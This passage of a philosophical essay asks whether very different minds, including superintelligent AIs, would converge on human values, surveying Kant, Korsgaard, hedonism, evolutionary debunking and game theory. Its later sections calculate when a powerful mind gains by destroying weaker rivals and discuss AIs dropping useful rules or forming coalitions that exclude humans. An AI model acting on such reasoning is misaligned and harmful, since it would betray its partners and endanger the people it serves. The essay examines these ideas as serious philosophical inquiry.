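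A man needs money and can get a loan only by promising to repay it, but he knows he never will. Kant asks what would happen if everyone in need made such promises. Nobody would believe the promises or lend money because of them, so the man could not get his loan this way. He cannot consistently will both that he gets the money by promising and that everyone acts as he does.

Now suppose a bodiless mind wants to use a telescope that another mind controls. It promises to return the telescope after a year but intends to keep it. If every mind that wanted something made false promises to get it, no mind would hand over a telescope in return for a promise. The contradiction is the same, although the bodiless mind has no use for money and no fear of prison. Kant's objection holds even if nobody would ever discover the lie, because the mind would still be relying on others to keep a rule from which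 it exempts itself.

The result of Kant's universal law test depends on what the other minds are like. In a colony of minds that believed every promise, however often they had been cheated, everyone could make false promises to get loans and lending would go on as usual. The maxim of borrowing on a false promise could therefore be a universal law there without contradiction.

Kant's second formula, that we must always treat rational beings as ends and never merely as means, deals better with this case. A lender who believes a false promise has agreed to lend its telescope but not to give it away. It also couldn't agree to be deceived, because it would then know about the deception. The borrower therefore uses the lender merely as a means, however credulous the lender is.

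The duty to help others also depends on the second formula. Kant first argues that a prosperous man can't will that nobody ever help anyone, because he may need help one day. But a mind that could never need help could easily will this. Under the second formula, other rational beings are ends in themselves, and Kant says their ends must therefore, as far as possible, be mine too. This gives even a self-sufficient mind a reason to help. Whether the duty applies to every rational mind therefore depends on whether every reasoner has to accept that rational beings are ends in themselves.

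### From valuing anything to valuing rational nature

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Korsgaard (1992) tries to show that they do. She starts from the fact that we can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason to act. For example, a nurse who wants to leave a long shift early might ask whether being tired is a good enough reason, and decide to stay because her colleagues depend on her. Korsgaard says that the nurse is acting on a practical identity, a description of herself that she values, in this case as a nurse.

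If the nurse changed jobs, she would no longer have this reason. But she couldn't give up every such identity and still act for reasons. She needs one because she is a creature that has to decide which of its desires to act on, and this is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. So if the nurse takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value the humanity from which they all come. The same would be true of a bodiless mind that cared only about prime numbers, if it could ask whether another proof was worth its time.

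The source of value need not itself be valuable. Soil, for example, is a condition of every rose's beauty without being beautiful. Korsgaard later changed this part of the argument. In *Valuing Our Humanity* she says she no longer needs the general thesis that a condition of all value must itself have value. On her account, to value a person is to treat the things that person chooses or cares about as worth having. If the nurse treats her own projects as worthwhile, she is already valuing herself.

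This argument is an improvement, but it still has to show why valuing oneself requires valuing others. In Kant's own version, every rational being regards its existence as an end for the same reason that I regard mine as one. Caligula might disagree about the reason. If he values his own will because it is rational, he is inconsistent unless he also values his victims' wills, which are rational too. If he values it because it is his, he can consistently value only his own will, and so can each of his victims.

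Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. On her view, Caligula can't understand a victim's plea to stop without recognising a reason to stop. But he may understand that his victim has a reason without treating it as a reason for him, just as the shopkeeper understands her rival's reason to cut prices. Unless Korsgaard can rule this out, she has shown only that every reflective mind must value itself.

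### The shmagent

Korsgaard also argued that acting is a way of making oneself into a unified agent, and that nobody can do this while ignoring the standards of practical reason. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which derives moral and rational requirements from what it is to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objected that this only changes the question from "why be moral?" to "why be an agent?"

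Enoch imagines a shmagent, a being much like an agent but without whatever aim constitutivists think all agents have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it isn't acting unless it aims to constitute itself, it replies that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Someone who moves a bishop like a knight isn't playing chess, but this matters to him only if he has a reason to play chess. Likewise, Enoch thinks, the rules of agency matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and constitutivists can't get that reason from the rules.

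Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess in two ways. Playing chess, like any other activity of this kind, is a way of being an agent. And although we can step away from chess to consider whether it is worth playing, we can't step away from agency to consider whether it is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. Even a woman who takes a sleeping pill to stop thinking for the night uses her agency to decide to take it. A shmagent that demands a reason to be an agent is therefore doing what it claims not to care about.

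In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch returns to the argument and says that the standards of agency might still be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. For example, a man whose captors force him to play chess for the rest of his life can't escape the game, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to care about checkmate. Showing that the shmagent contradicts itself when it argues with us doesn't help much either, because we can worry that our own standards are arbitrary even if nobody can defend that worry consistently.

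*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different defence, that agents may have reasons because of what agency is, even if there is no further reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a person can have good reasons to eat without having had any reason to be born needing food. But a constitutivist who gives this answer must still explain why the aims built into agency provide reasons when the aims that captors force on a man do not.

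Enoch's objection is about authority, so it matters less for predicting which values minds will reach. An aim that every agent shared could lead them to agree even if it were arbitrary. But it is doubtful that every agent has an aim that leads to respect for others. Ferrero doesn't try to derive moral rules from agency, and he notes that some critics think agency is too thin a basis for them. He describes agents in general as shaping what they do in response to reasons, and as able to ask for reasons and give them. Caligula fits this description, since he can explain exactly why he chose a particular victim and instrument.

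Constitutivists could say that Caligula is failing as an agent, but they then have to explain how someone can fail at agency and still be an agent. A man who ignores the rules of chess altogether isn't playing badly, because he isn't playing. But a house with a leaking roof is still a house, just a poor one. If agency is like a house, Caligula can be a bad agent, though constitutivists still need to identify the defect in his agency when his plans are perfectly coherent.

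### Which minds the argument reaches

A moral standard can bind someone who has misunderstood it, just as the rules of arithmetic bind a child who adds up wrongly. Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about intelligent aliens, therefore goes too far in saying that if moral standards bind all possible rational beings, as Kant seems to hold, then every rational species must share the same moral judgements. Kant did think that ordinary people can work out what they ought to do without help from philosophers. He was much less confident that they do it because they ought to. He wrote that experience can't establish with certainty even one case in which somebody acted purely from duty, because a hidden self-interested motive is always possible.

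The argument covers the bodiless mind from the start of our inquiry, because that mind asks itself what is worth pursuing. It doesn't cover everything we might call intelligent. A route planner, for example, might compare ten thousand ways across a city and select the shortest. It conforms to the rules of its program, but it has no maxim and doesn't assess whether the shortest route is worth taking. Kant would group it with the falling stone, because it doesn't will anything and so can't will inconsistently.

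A much more powerful calculating system could be the same in this respect. It might constantly revise its plans, and even model its own future behaviour, to raise some number as high as possible. If it never asked whether it had any reason to raise the number, Korsgaard's argument would not apply to it, because she starts from a mind that needs reasons before it can act. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be entirely indifferent to the standards of agency, including a "wanton", a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them move it. He doesn't count them against constitutivism, because they aren't asking anyone for a justification. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it leaves these beings outside the argument, however clever they are.

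Kant's claim about all rational beings therefore leaves open how many minds have a will in his sense. It also leaves open whether a superintelligence would have one and, if it did, whether it would obey the moral law.

### Sex, marriage and children

Because Kant derives the moral law without mentioning bodies, it contains nothing about sex, romance or children. The *Groundwork* also places little value on them. Kant describes a life of idleness, amusement and procreation as one that no rational being could will for everyone. He also says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, meaning desires that depend on sensation. If so, a mind that had never wanted a mate would lack nothing it had reason to want. But Kant later wrote that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be harmful.

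Kant discusses the family in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he applies the law to human beings. Sexual desire worried him because he thought that two people who satisfy it use each other's bodies and so treat each other as things. His solution was marriage, in which each spouse acquires a lifelong right over the other. Because the right is mutual, each gets back what they gave away. It is hard to see how this helps, since if it is wrong to use a person merely as a means, two people who do it to each other both do wrong. Spouses can avoid the problem by caring about each other's whole lives, but no exchange of rights can guarantee that they will.

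Kant also held that only a man and a woman can marry, and he condemned sex between people of the same sex as unnatural. The formula of universal law supports neither view, and he probably took both from the society around him.

Kant's account of parental duty is more promising. He argues that parents bring a person into the world without that person's consent, so they owe the child care until it can look after itself, and they should try to make it content with the condition they have put it in. This argument doesn't depend on pregnancy or parental love. If it is sound, a bodiless mind that deliberately creates another reasoner has the same duties to it.

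Suppose a sexless reasoner of this kind meets a couple whose baby is ill. Kant's law forbids it to lie to them or to experiment on them without their consent. It should also help them find medicine, because it must make their ends its own as far as possible. But it would adopt this end only because the couple have it. If they were just as devoted to restoring an old boat, it would have the same kind of reason to help with that. Kant's law gives the reasoner no duty to fall in love or to want a child, although some philosophers think that love is a response to the value of persons. If people everywhere stopped falling in love, and nobody minded, the law would give it no reason to regret the change.

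## Pleasure and pain as values any feeling mind could find

Some philosophers think that pain and pleasure are the values that very different minds are most likely to discover, because anyone in agony seems to learn from the agony itself that it is bad. To learn this, a mind needs only experiences with valence, meaning a pleasant or unpleasant character. A newborn baby can't act on principles, so Kant's law doesn't bind it, but it can be in pain. An octopus or an alien might also have experiences with valence, even if it had little else in common with us.

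Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only displeasure is bad for its own sake. A hedonist needs two steps to get from one mind's agony to values that many minds would share. The first goes from "my pain is bad for me" to "pain is bad, whoever feels it". The second goes from there to impartial concern, which gives a stranger's pain as much weight as one's own. Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer, could object to either step.

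### What introspection can find

Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* starts from how deeply people have disagreed about morality. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Much of the ancient world also thought that genocide could be a duty. If moral facts are objective, at least one side in every such disagreement is wrong, so the usual ways of forming moral beliefs must produce many false ones. Sinhababu concludes that we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from an unusually reliable process.

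In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu says he thinks we know of just one reliable way to form moral beliefs, which is phenomenal introspection. This means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like, as when we notice that seeing a lemon is a brighter experience than seeing a lump of coal. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher known for doubting introspection, accepts that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. Sinhababu says that when he attends to pleasure, he finds that it is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant and is convinced again. He compares the method to Galileo's use of the telescope. People knew that telescopes were accurate about distant things on Earth, so they had a reason to believe what they saw through one near Jupiter.

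But "pleasure feels good" and "pleasure is good" may be different claims. The first describes an experience, and the second implies the experience is worth having or bringing about. Caligula accepts that his victims' pain feels bad, and he doesn't seem to have missed anything he could learn by introspection.

Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that the appeal to direct acquaintance fails on two accounts of goodness. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, hedonists still have to explain how anyone could detect it. If goodness is pleasure, knowing what pleasure feels like doesn't show that goodness and pleasure are identical.

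Sinhababu takes the second view, and compares it to the discovery that water is H₂O. He admits that someone can detect a thing under one description without recognising it under another, as a thirsty person can find water without knowing any chemistry. So he adds an argument about accuracy. He suggests that calling something good means that it should please every possible being with moral feelings such as hope and guilt. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, and he thinks it is accurate when it resembles its object, as a picture looks like its subject or "vroom vroom" sounds like a car. Everyone's pleasure resembles other pleasure, so pleasure should please them all.

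On this account, Caligula's delight is inaccurate because it doesn't resemble the torture that causes it. But a feeling can be accurate without resembling what it is about. Fear of a bear is accurate if the bear is dangerous, even if the bear isn't afraid.

### From my pain to anyone's

If introspection does reveal badness, the case for the first step is quite strong. If seeing lemon yellow is a bright experience for one person, it must be bright for anyone who has exactly the same experience. Sinhababu argues by the same reasoning that pain is bad wherever it occurs. We already reason this way about ourselves. Nobody can introspect next year's toothache, but hardly anyone doubts that it will be as bad as a similar one today.

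An egoist might reply that badness is always badness for somebody. Chocolate is poisonous for dogs, and it would be odd to ask whether it is also poisonous independently of any creature. In the same way, each pain might be bad for whoever has it, with no further fact that it is bad. Sinhababu has a good answer, which is that through introspection we learn only about the experience itself, so any badness we find that way belongs to the pain and not to its relation to its owner.

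Friedrich Nietzsche denied an earlier premise, that suffering is always bad in itself. Delon connects this with Nietzsche's doubts about how well we know our own minds. If people misread what they feel, their confidence that suffering is bad may also be mistaken. This is more plausible for a long illness that someone later says made her wiser than for a burning hand. But even the person who was ill may only mean that her suffering led to something good, which a hedonist can accept.

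### The point of view of the universe

Suppose you have a mild headache, a stranger has a severe migraine, and there is one tablet. You can agree that the migraine is worse and that its badness is objective, and still ask why you shouldn't keep the tablet.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason shows that, from "the point of view of the universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's. His principle of universal benevolence therefore requires each of us to give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller, or we are less sure what it is or whether we can bring it about. By this principle, you should hand over the tablet. But Sidgwick also found it credible that each person has most reason to pursue their own greatest good, and he couldn't show that either principle was mistaken. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

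In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to resolve the conflict between self-interest and universal benevolence in favour of benevolence by asking where the two beliefs came from. Our ancestors left more descendants if they favoured themselves and their relatives, so evolution can explain why we believe we should do this, whether or not the belief is true. It can't explain belief in universal benevolence in the same way, because anyone who acted on that belief would have spent food and effort on other people's children. They think we believe in universal benevolence because we can reason. Reasoning evolved because it solved practical problems, but a creature that can reason may also discover truths that don't help it survive.

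Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that if the impartial principle is a necessary truth, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who taught something similar. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly tie our duties to social roles or to returning favours, and that an egoist could just as easily quote them in support of self-love.

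The argument about origins is also weaker than it seems. A person who cared only about himself would have done badly in a small band whose members depended on one another. Crisp notes that evolution should have favoured concern for both oneself and one's relatives, rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality. If a belief becomes more credible because natural selection would not have favoured it, egoism therefore gains as much credibility as benevolence. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes 2019) argues that benevolence is open to the same kind of doubt as egoism.

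Crisp now leans towards impartiality for a different reason. He imagines visiting two planets. The rational beings on one are willing to sacrifice value for no reason, and those on the other will sacrifice their own good for others, without caring whose good it is. The first group seems less rational than the second. This is plausible, but it shows only that a mind can be unselfish without being irrational. To establish the second step, Crisp would need a third planet, where everyone looks after themselves, and a reason to think its inhabitants are making a mistake.

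He offers the beginning of an argument against egoism. If a person is only a series of experiences, with no lasting self underneath, egoism gives enormous importance to something that may not exist. But an egoist can accept this and still care about the series, just as a mother can keep caring about her daughter whichever view of the self is correct.

### Kahane's reply

Universal benevolence requires a mind to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what their good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content". Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) argues that this admission ruins their argument, because evolution explains the belief that pain is bad more easily than almost any of our other values. Kahane quotes Street's example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature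 would leave few descendants, whether or not pain is really bad.

If an evolutionary origin discredits a mother's belief that she should put her own child first, it also discredits her belief that the child's pain is bad. Some views of the good life might survive this challenge, such as the view that it consists in ascetic contemplation or in celibate communion with God. Utilitarians would not welcome that result. A mind that kept only universal benevolence and one of these views might try to give everybody more opportunities for contemplation, yet not think their pain was bad.

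De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, the theories are back on equal terms, and one of them may still be true. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members have been arguing about why their leader is so great. If they learn that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they should stop believing that he is great instead of going back to the argument.

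Kahane argues that any defence broad enough to protect the belief that pain is bad will probably protect partiality too. For example, utilitarians could say that reflection confirms that pain is bad, whatever first led us to think so. But many parents have reflected and still believe that they should put their own children first.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, tries to break this link by suggesting that our earliest ancestors may have hated pain before injuries caused them any. If pain is so obviously bad that even simple creatures can't miss it, every creature would already have hated it, and those that happened to feel pain when injured would have avoided injury better. Evolution would then explain why injuries hurt, but we would hate pain because it is bad.

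Bramble recognises that pain and the hatred of it might instead have evolved together. He objects that we could then have evolved to hate almost any feeling, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that other feelings don't. However, pain would also seem this way if evolution had made it hard to ignore, since an animal that only mildly disliked having a broken leg would probably not live long.

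Sinhababu's reply is better, because it doesn't depend on how the hatred of pain arose. He argues that evolution made introspection reliable because creatures need to know what they are experiencing to learn about their surroundings, and that our knowledge that pain is bad is a by-product. But this would make introspection reliable about what pain is like, which Caligula already knows, not about whether pain is bad.

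None of this is a good reason to doubt that agony is bad. Kahane thinks that if we know any claim about value with certainty, we know this one. His argument is a problem for people who want to use evolution to reject partiality but keep everything else.

### Minds that feel differently, or not at all

Large differences in what causes pleasure and pain don't prevent convergence. An alien that finds sunlight agonising and broken bones delightful could still discover that agony is bad. If it took both of the hedonist's steps, it would have the same final values as a human hedonist. Those values would imply that we should keep the alien out of the sun and that it should avoid breaking our bones.

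The case would be harder if the alien's good experiences were nothing like ours. Sinhababu thinks all pleasures share one minimal quality, which is that they feel good. But he allows that pleasures might feel good in fundamentally different ways, and that each would then have its own kind of goodness. In that case the alien might know of a value that no human could find by introspection, and we would have no obvious way to decide how much of its pleasure was worth an hour of ours.

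The bodiless mind may feel nothing. It could learn which nerves fire when someone touches a hot stove, predict that she will pull her hand away, and calculate what she would pay for an anaesthetic. Sinhababu thinks that if we couldn't have feelings such as hope and guilt, goodness would be as hard for us to understand as yellow is for someone who has never seen it. But a woman blind from birth can learn from other people that lemons are yellow. The bodiless mind might similarly accept that agony is bad after thousands of creatures with no common ancestry had reported it. Its belief would be only as reliable as their reports, and it would have to separate what they had noticed in their own experience from whatever else they said about right and wrong.

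Even if a mind came to believe that agony is bad, it might not act on that belief. Sinhababu is an externalist, so on his view the belief alone would not be enough to motivate action. Creatures in pain usually want it to stop, so the motivation claim looks secure for a mind's own pain, but much less so for someone else's. A mind without feelings has no pain of its own to start from. So this route can lead to widely shared aims only if most minds have feelings and most of those care about the feelings of others.

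### Sex, love and children

A hedonist values sex, romance and child-rearing for the experiences they produce, so hedonism is more favorable to sex than Kant was. For a hedonist, the pleasure that two men or two women take in each other is as good as anyone else's. Someone who feels guilty about sex may come to believe that even its pleasure is bad, but Sinhababu attributes this belief to the guilt and not to introspection.

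Hedonism gives less support to love. If a pill gave a couple all the pleasure of loving and being loved, hedonism would give them no reason to regret losing the real thing. Sidgwick also thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends on us equally. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. Sidgwick's principle allows a father to give his daughter most of his attention, because he knows what frightens her and is at home when she wakes at night. But if a machine could comfort her just as well, he would lose that reason.

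Suppose there are two populations of a million people. In the first, people have jobs, friends, quarrels, love affairs and children, and each has 60 units of well-being. In the second, each person does nothing but feel the same intense bliss at every moment, and has 90 units. The totals are 60 million and 90 million, so a hedonist who wants as much well-being as possible must prefer the second population. She must prefer it even if it has only 700,000 people, because its total would still be 63 million.

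A hedonist can't reply that people would get bored, because then they wouldn't have 90 units each, and boredom would only be a reason to design the bliss better. Someone who thinks love is good in itself has the stronger objection that the second population has 90 units of pleasure per person, not of well-being. The example therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it does show that a mind could agree with us completely about agony, and want to end it as much as we do, yet replace nearly everything else people care about.

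### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), offers pleasure without monotony. It stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are really floating in a tank. You can choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once you are inside you won't know that they aren't real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, even if the machine offered them far more pleasure than their own lives. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience matters.

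Some people who refuse to plug into the experience machine may have reasons that a hedonist can accept. They may worry that the machine will break down, or that their families will miss them. We can remove these reasons by supposing that the machine is perfectly safe and that everyone else can plug in too. People may also just be attached to the lives they have. Suppose you learned that you had been in a machine since birth, and that your real life outside would be rather less pleasant. You might well choose to stay, even though that means choosing illusion over reality. This is a good reason not to treat the refusal to plug in as decisive. It doesn't show that the refusal is entirely a mistake, because staying would also keep you with the only people you had ever seemed to know.

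Sinhababu accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive, citing Nozick's experience machine as an example. He replies that moral intuitions come from the same unreliable processes that led people to approve of slavery and genocide, so we shouldn't rely on them here. A hedonist could add that evolution gave us a strong interest in real food and real children because people content with imaginary ones would leave no descendants. But if she uses this against Nozick, she invites Kahane's reply that evolution gave us our interest in pleasure too.

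Suppose a woman is raising a daughter and has 60 units of well-being. An experience machine would give her 61 units by simulating life with the same daughter and slightly better weather. The real girl would be just as happy with her aunt. A hedonist has to say that it would be better for the woman to plug in. She may answer that she wants her daughter, not the experience of having one. Introspection can't show that she is wrong, because it produces beliefs only about experiences, and she cares about another person. Sinhababu would say that she has no reliable grounds for thinking it matters whether the girl is real. But he says his hedonism leads us to doubt such further values, not to deny them, so a mind that accepted his whole argument could still wonder whether she had a reason to stay.

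## Cooperation as a value that many societies of minds would reach

Some philosophers and scientists think that the need to cooperate could lead very different minds to similar values. Wherever several agents live together, the same problems recur, and only some ways of behaving solve them. For example, agents that want to trade need to know whether the others will keep their word, even if they have never felt anything. Agents that find these solutions may come to regard honesty, fairness and returning favours as good, even if there are no moral facts for them to discover.

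### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two bodiless minds each watch half of the sky and exchange their observations once a year. Either can send real data or cheat by sending worthless data, which take no effort to produce. If both send real data, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If they exchange data only once, a mind that cares only about its own gains will cheat whatever it expects the other to do, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If both minds reason this way, each gets 1 instead of 3.

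Now suppose the exchange happens every year, and each mind retaliates permanently. It sends real data until the other cheats, and from then on it always cheats. Let *w* be the weight a mind gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. The weight is below 1 if the mind is impatient, or if the exchanges might come to an end. Honesty is then worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so the weight *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

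Neither mind needs sympathy or a conscience for this to work, so the argument might apply to many minds. But it shows only that cooperation can last once it has begun. If each mind expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by being the only honest one, however patient it is. Cooperation also fails if both know which exchange will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so both will cheat then. Neither then has any later cooperation to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both cheat from the start.

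Permanent retaliation also requires the victim to survive. Suppose one mind is strong enough to destroy the other, which brings it 5 this year and *s* in each later year, when it is alone. It then prefers honesty only if the weight it gives the future is at least 2/(5 − *s*). If *s* is 1, this threshold is the same as before, because the mind gets as much alone as it would under permanent retaliation. If *s* is 2, the weight must be at least two-thirds. If *s* is 3 or more, no weight below 1 is enough. A conqueror that took over its victim's telescopes might earn 4 a year. At a weight of 0.9, destroying the other mind would then be worth 41, compared with 30 for cooperating. Greater patience would make destruction more attractive, since at 0.99 the figures are 401 and 300.

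### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Exchange is only one of the problems that agents have to solve when they live together. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues have a theory, morality-as-cooperation, on which morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to such problems. *Trust and Cooperation* lists the seven problems they identify and the values that correspond to them:

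| Problem | What people regard as good |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family duty |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Loyalty to the group |
| Exchanging goods and favours | Reciprocity |
| Settling a conflict by showing strength | Bravery |
| Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect |
| Dividing something that several people want | Fairness |
| Deciding who keeps what someone already holds | Property rights |

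*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory by searching anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these seven kinds of behaviour. The study included only societies with at least 1,200 pages of description, according to Vridar's *Universals of Morality Without God* (2024), which quotes a book by Whitehouse. The judgements were uniformly favourable. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. A society may hold a value that is missing from its records, because the anthropologists may never have asked about it.

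These results are good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of cooperating, but much weaker evidence about what people would do when two kinds of cooperation conflict. An official who gives his nephew a job is helping a relative but treating the other applicants unfairly. Two societies could agree that family duty and fairness are both good, yet disagree about whether he did wrong.

People also cooperate more readily with some people than with others. In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues list an earlier survey that rated loyalty to the local community as moderate to especially high in 77 of 83 societies (about 93%), and loyalty to the wider society as moderate to especially high in 60 of 84 (about 71%). ProSocial World (2018) is too quick to say that "everyone agrees" that it is right to promote the common good, because people who agree about that may disagree about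 whose good is included.

The same essay claims that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon". A search for seven cooperative values can't establish this, because it wouldn't find values of other kinds. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions and the related value of purity. For example, someone may think it wrong to eat a forbidden animal without believing that eating it cheats anyone.

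Family duty is on the list, but the repeated game doesn't explain it well. A mother feeds a baby who can't repay her, and biologists explain her care by the genes they share. Minds that weren't born might never face the problem of caring for relatives. Their morality could include strict rules about exchange and property but none about parents and children.

All these societies are also human. Their members have the same kind of brain and many of the same instincts, and neighbouring peoples have had a long time to copy one another. The fact that many human societies value reciprocity is therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of minds than agreement between humans and a very different species would be.

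### Competition between artificial minds

In a workshop keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) asked what would happen to values in a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs. He disputes the common fear that competition would eliminate every value that doesn't help an AI gain resources or copy itself, arguing that living things have always faced this kind of competition. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet they haven't become a single species, because when one kind does well, the others gain by evolving ways to counter it.

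Human values came from the same process. Friends help each other in trouble, so creatures that can form friendships tend to do better. Anger makes people punish cheats, and Millidge thinks even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures then turn such drives into ideals like justice and charity. Millidge expects that a society of AIs might invent something similar for the same reasons.

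Societies of minds would come to value cooperation only if their members were roughly equal in power, had something to gain from one another, could communicate, and could remember who had cheated before. Cooperation is much harder to sustain between strangers who will never meet again. The best reply to someone who always cheats is always to cheat, so Millidge goes too far in calling a forgiving kind of tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move but sometimes overlooks an offence, the optimal strategy.

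Two further conditions are that minds can't read one another's thoughts and that they can do only so much calculation. If minds could read one another's thoughts, nobody could get away with cheating, and values that exist to prevent it might disappear. Millidge treats "thou shalt not steal" as a shortcut for agents who can't work out, each time, whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out every time wouldn't need the rule. On this account, a more powerful intellect may have less use for moral values, whereas a moral realist would expect better reasoners to come closer to them.

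Cooperation doesn't require strictly equal power because, as Millidge points out, being more powerful than any one other mind is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. Suppose the strong mind exchanges data honestly with three weaker ones and gains 3 a year from each, or 9 in all. If it destroys one of them, it gets 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 that year. But the two survivors then start to cheat it, so in each later year it gets 4 from the captured telescopes and 1 from each survivor, or only 6. Cooperation is then the better choice at any weight of 0.4 or more. The survivors' threat works because the strong mind can't destroy all three at once. If it could, it would get 15 that year and 12 in each later year, with no survivors left to cheat it.

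Commenters on the talk thought that Millidge expected too much convergence. One argued that evolution could have made tool-using social animals in several ways, with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, though both legs work for walking. Similarly, two species might both punish cheats, one through anger and the other by calmly refusing to share food, and the second might not have anything we'd recognise as a sense of justice.

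Another commenter accepted that machines might have trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no reason to expect their coalitions to include humans. Corporations already make agreements and protect their reputations, and this is useful to us, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third mentioned how humans treat other species. A defender of the talk conceded that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs needn't involve humans. The argument still supports the breadth claim, that many minds would arrive at rules of cooperation. It supports the match claim much less, because people who value kindness don't usually mean kindness among members of a coalition that excludes them.

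### Whether useful rules become final values

Honesty has only instrumental value for the two minds with telescopes, which keep their agreements because they benefit from doing so. If the weight they gave to the future fell from 0.9 to 0.4, they would start to cheat, and neither would feel that it had lost anything except data. A person who values honesty for its own sake would at least hesitate to cheat.

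One of Millidge's commenters thinks that people easily drop rules they learned because they were useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. Friendship is different, because if someone abandons you as soon as you stop being useful, you conclude that he was never your friend. The commenter thinks that real friendship comes from drives that evolution built into us, and that a strategic AI could do everything friends do for one another without such drives.

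*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) gives a more hopeful account, called "intrinsification", in which a mind may come to value something for its own sake if it reliably leads to rewards for long enough. A child might first tell the truth to avoid punishment, and as an adult tell it even when a lie would be safe. This seems to happen to people, but Bostrom says that in humans particular emotions and biases help it along, and that psychopaths may lack them. So whether a useful rule becomes a final value depends on the psychology of the mind that follows it. Two minds could cooperate throughout a very long repeated game, with only one of them coming to care about the other.

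*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) considers how an AI might come to share human values without being forced to. If moral truths are like theorems, humans and AIs may discover the same ones. If there are no such truths, their values might still converge, just as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. For example, any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Sekatskaya thinks such norms could be acceptable to any rational agents who need to cooperate to survive, even if the norms don't exist independently of agents.

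The comparison with sharks and dolphins is apt, though perhaps not in the way she intends. A dolphin is shaped like a shark, but it still has to surface to breathe. Water constrains a fast swimmer's shape much more than its internal anatomy. Similarly, cooperation may constrain how minds treat one another but barely constrain their final values. The rule against killing also protects only members of the group, and human societies that enforced it strictly have often gone to war.

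Sekatskaya adds that AIs could acquire human norms from the human writing they learn from. Such an AI would agree with us because it had inherited our values, as a child inherits its parents' religion, so its agreement would not be evidence that many minds would reach those values independently.

An AI might also be able to rewrite itself, so Sekatskaya asks why it would keep values that got in its way. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies and might even make you enjoy killing them. Someone offers you a reward for taking it, and nobody would punish you. You would refuse because you judge the change by your current values, and by those it would be terrible. An AI that really identified with human-friendly values would have the same reason to keep them.

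This argument is convincing for values that a mind already holds for their own sake, but it applies equally to good and bad ones. Caligula would refuse a pill that made him kind. The argument doesn't apply to rules that a mind follows only because they benefit it. If the two minds with telescopes could delete their habit of honesty once it stopped benefiting them, they would have no reason to keep it.

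Sekatskaya also thinks that AIs will keep these values only if humans respect the AIs' autonomy and give them legal rights. That may be good advice for dealing with a powerful agent, but it makes the values look more like the terms of a bargain than like the values of someone who refuses the pill, since her refusal doesn't depend on babies respecting her rights.

### Norms made by powerful civilisations

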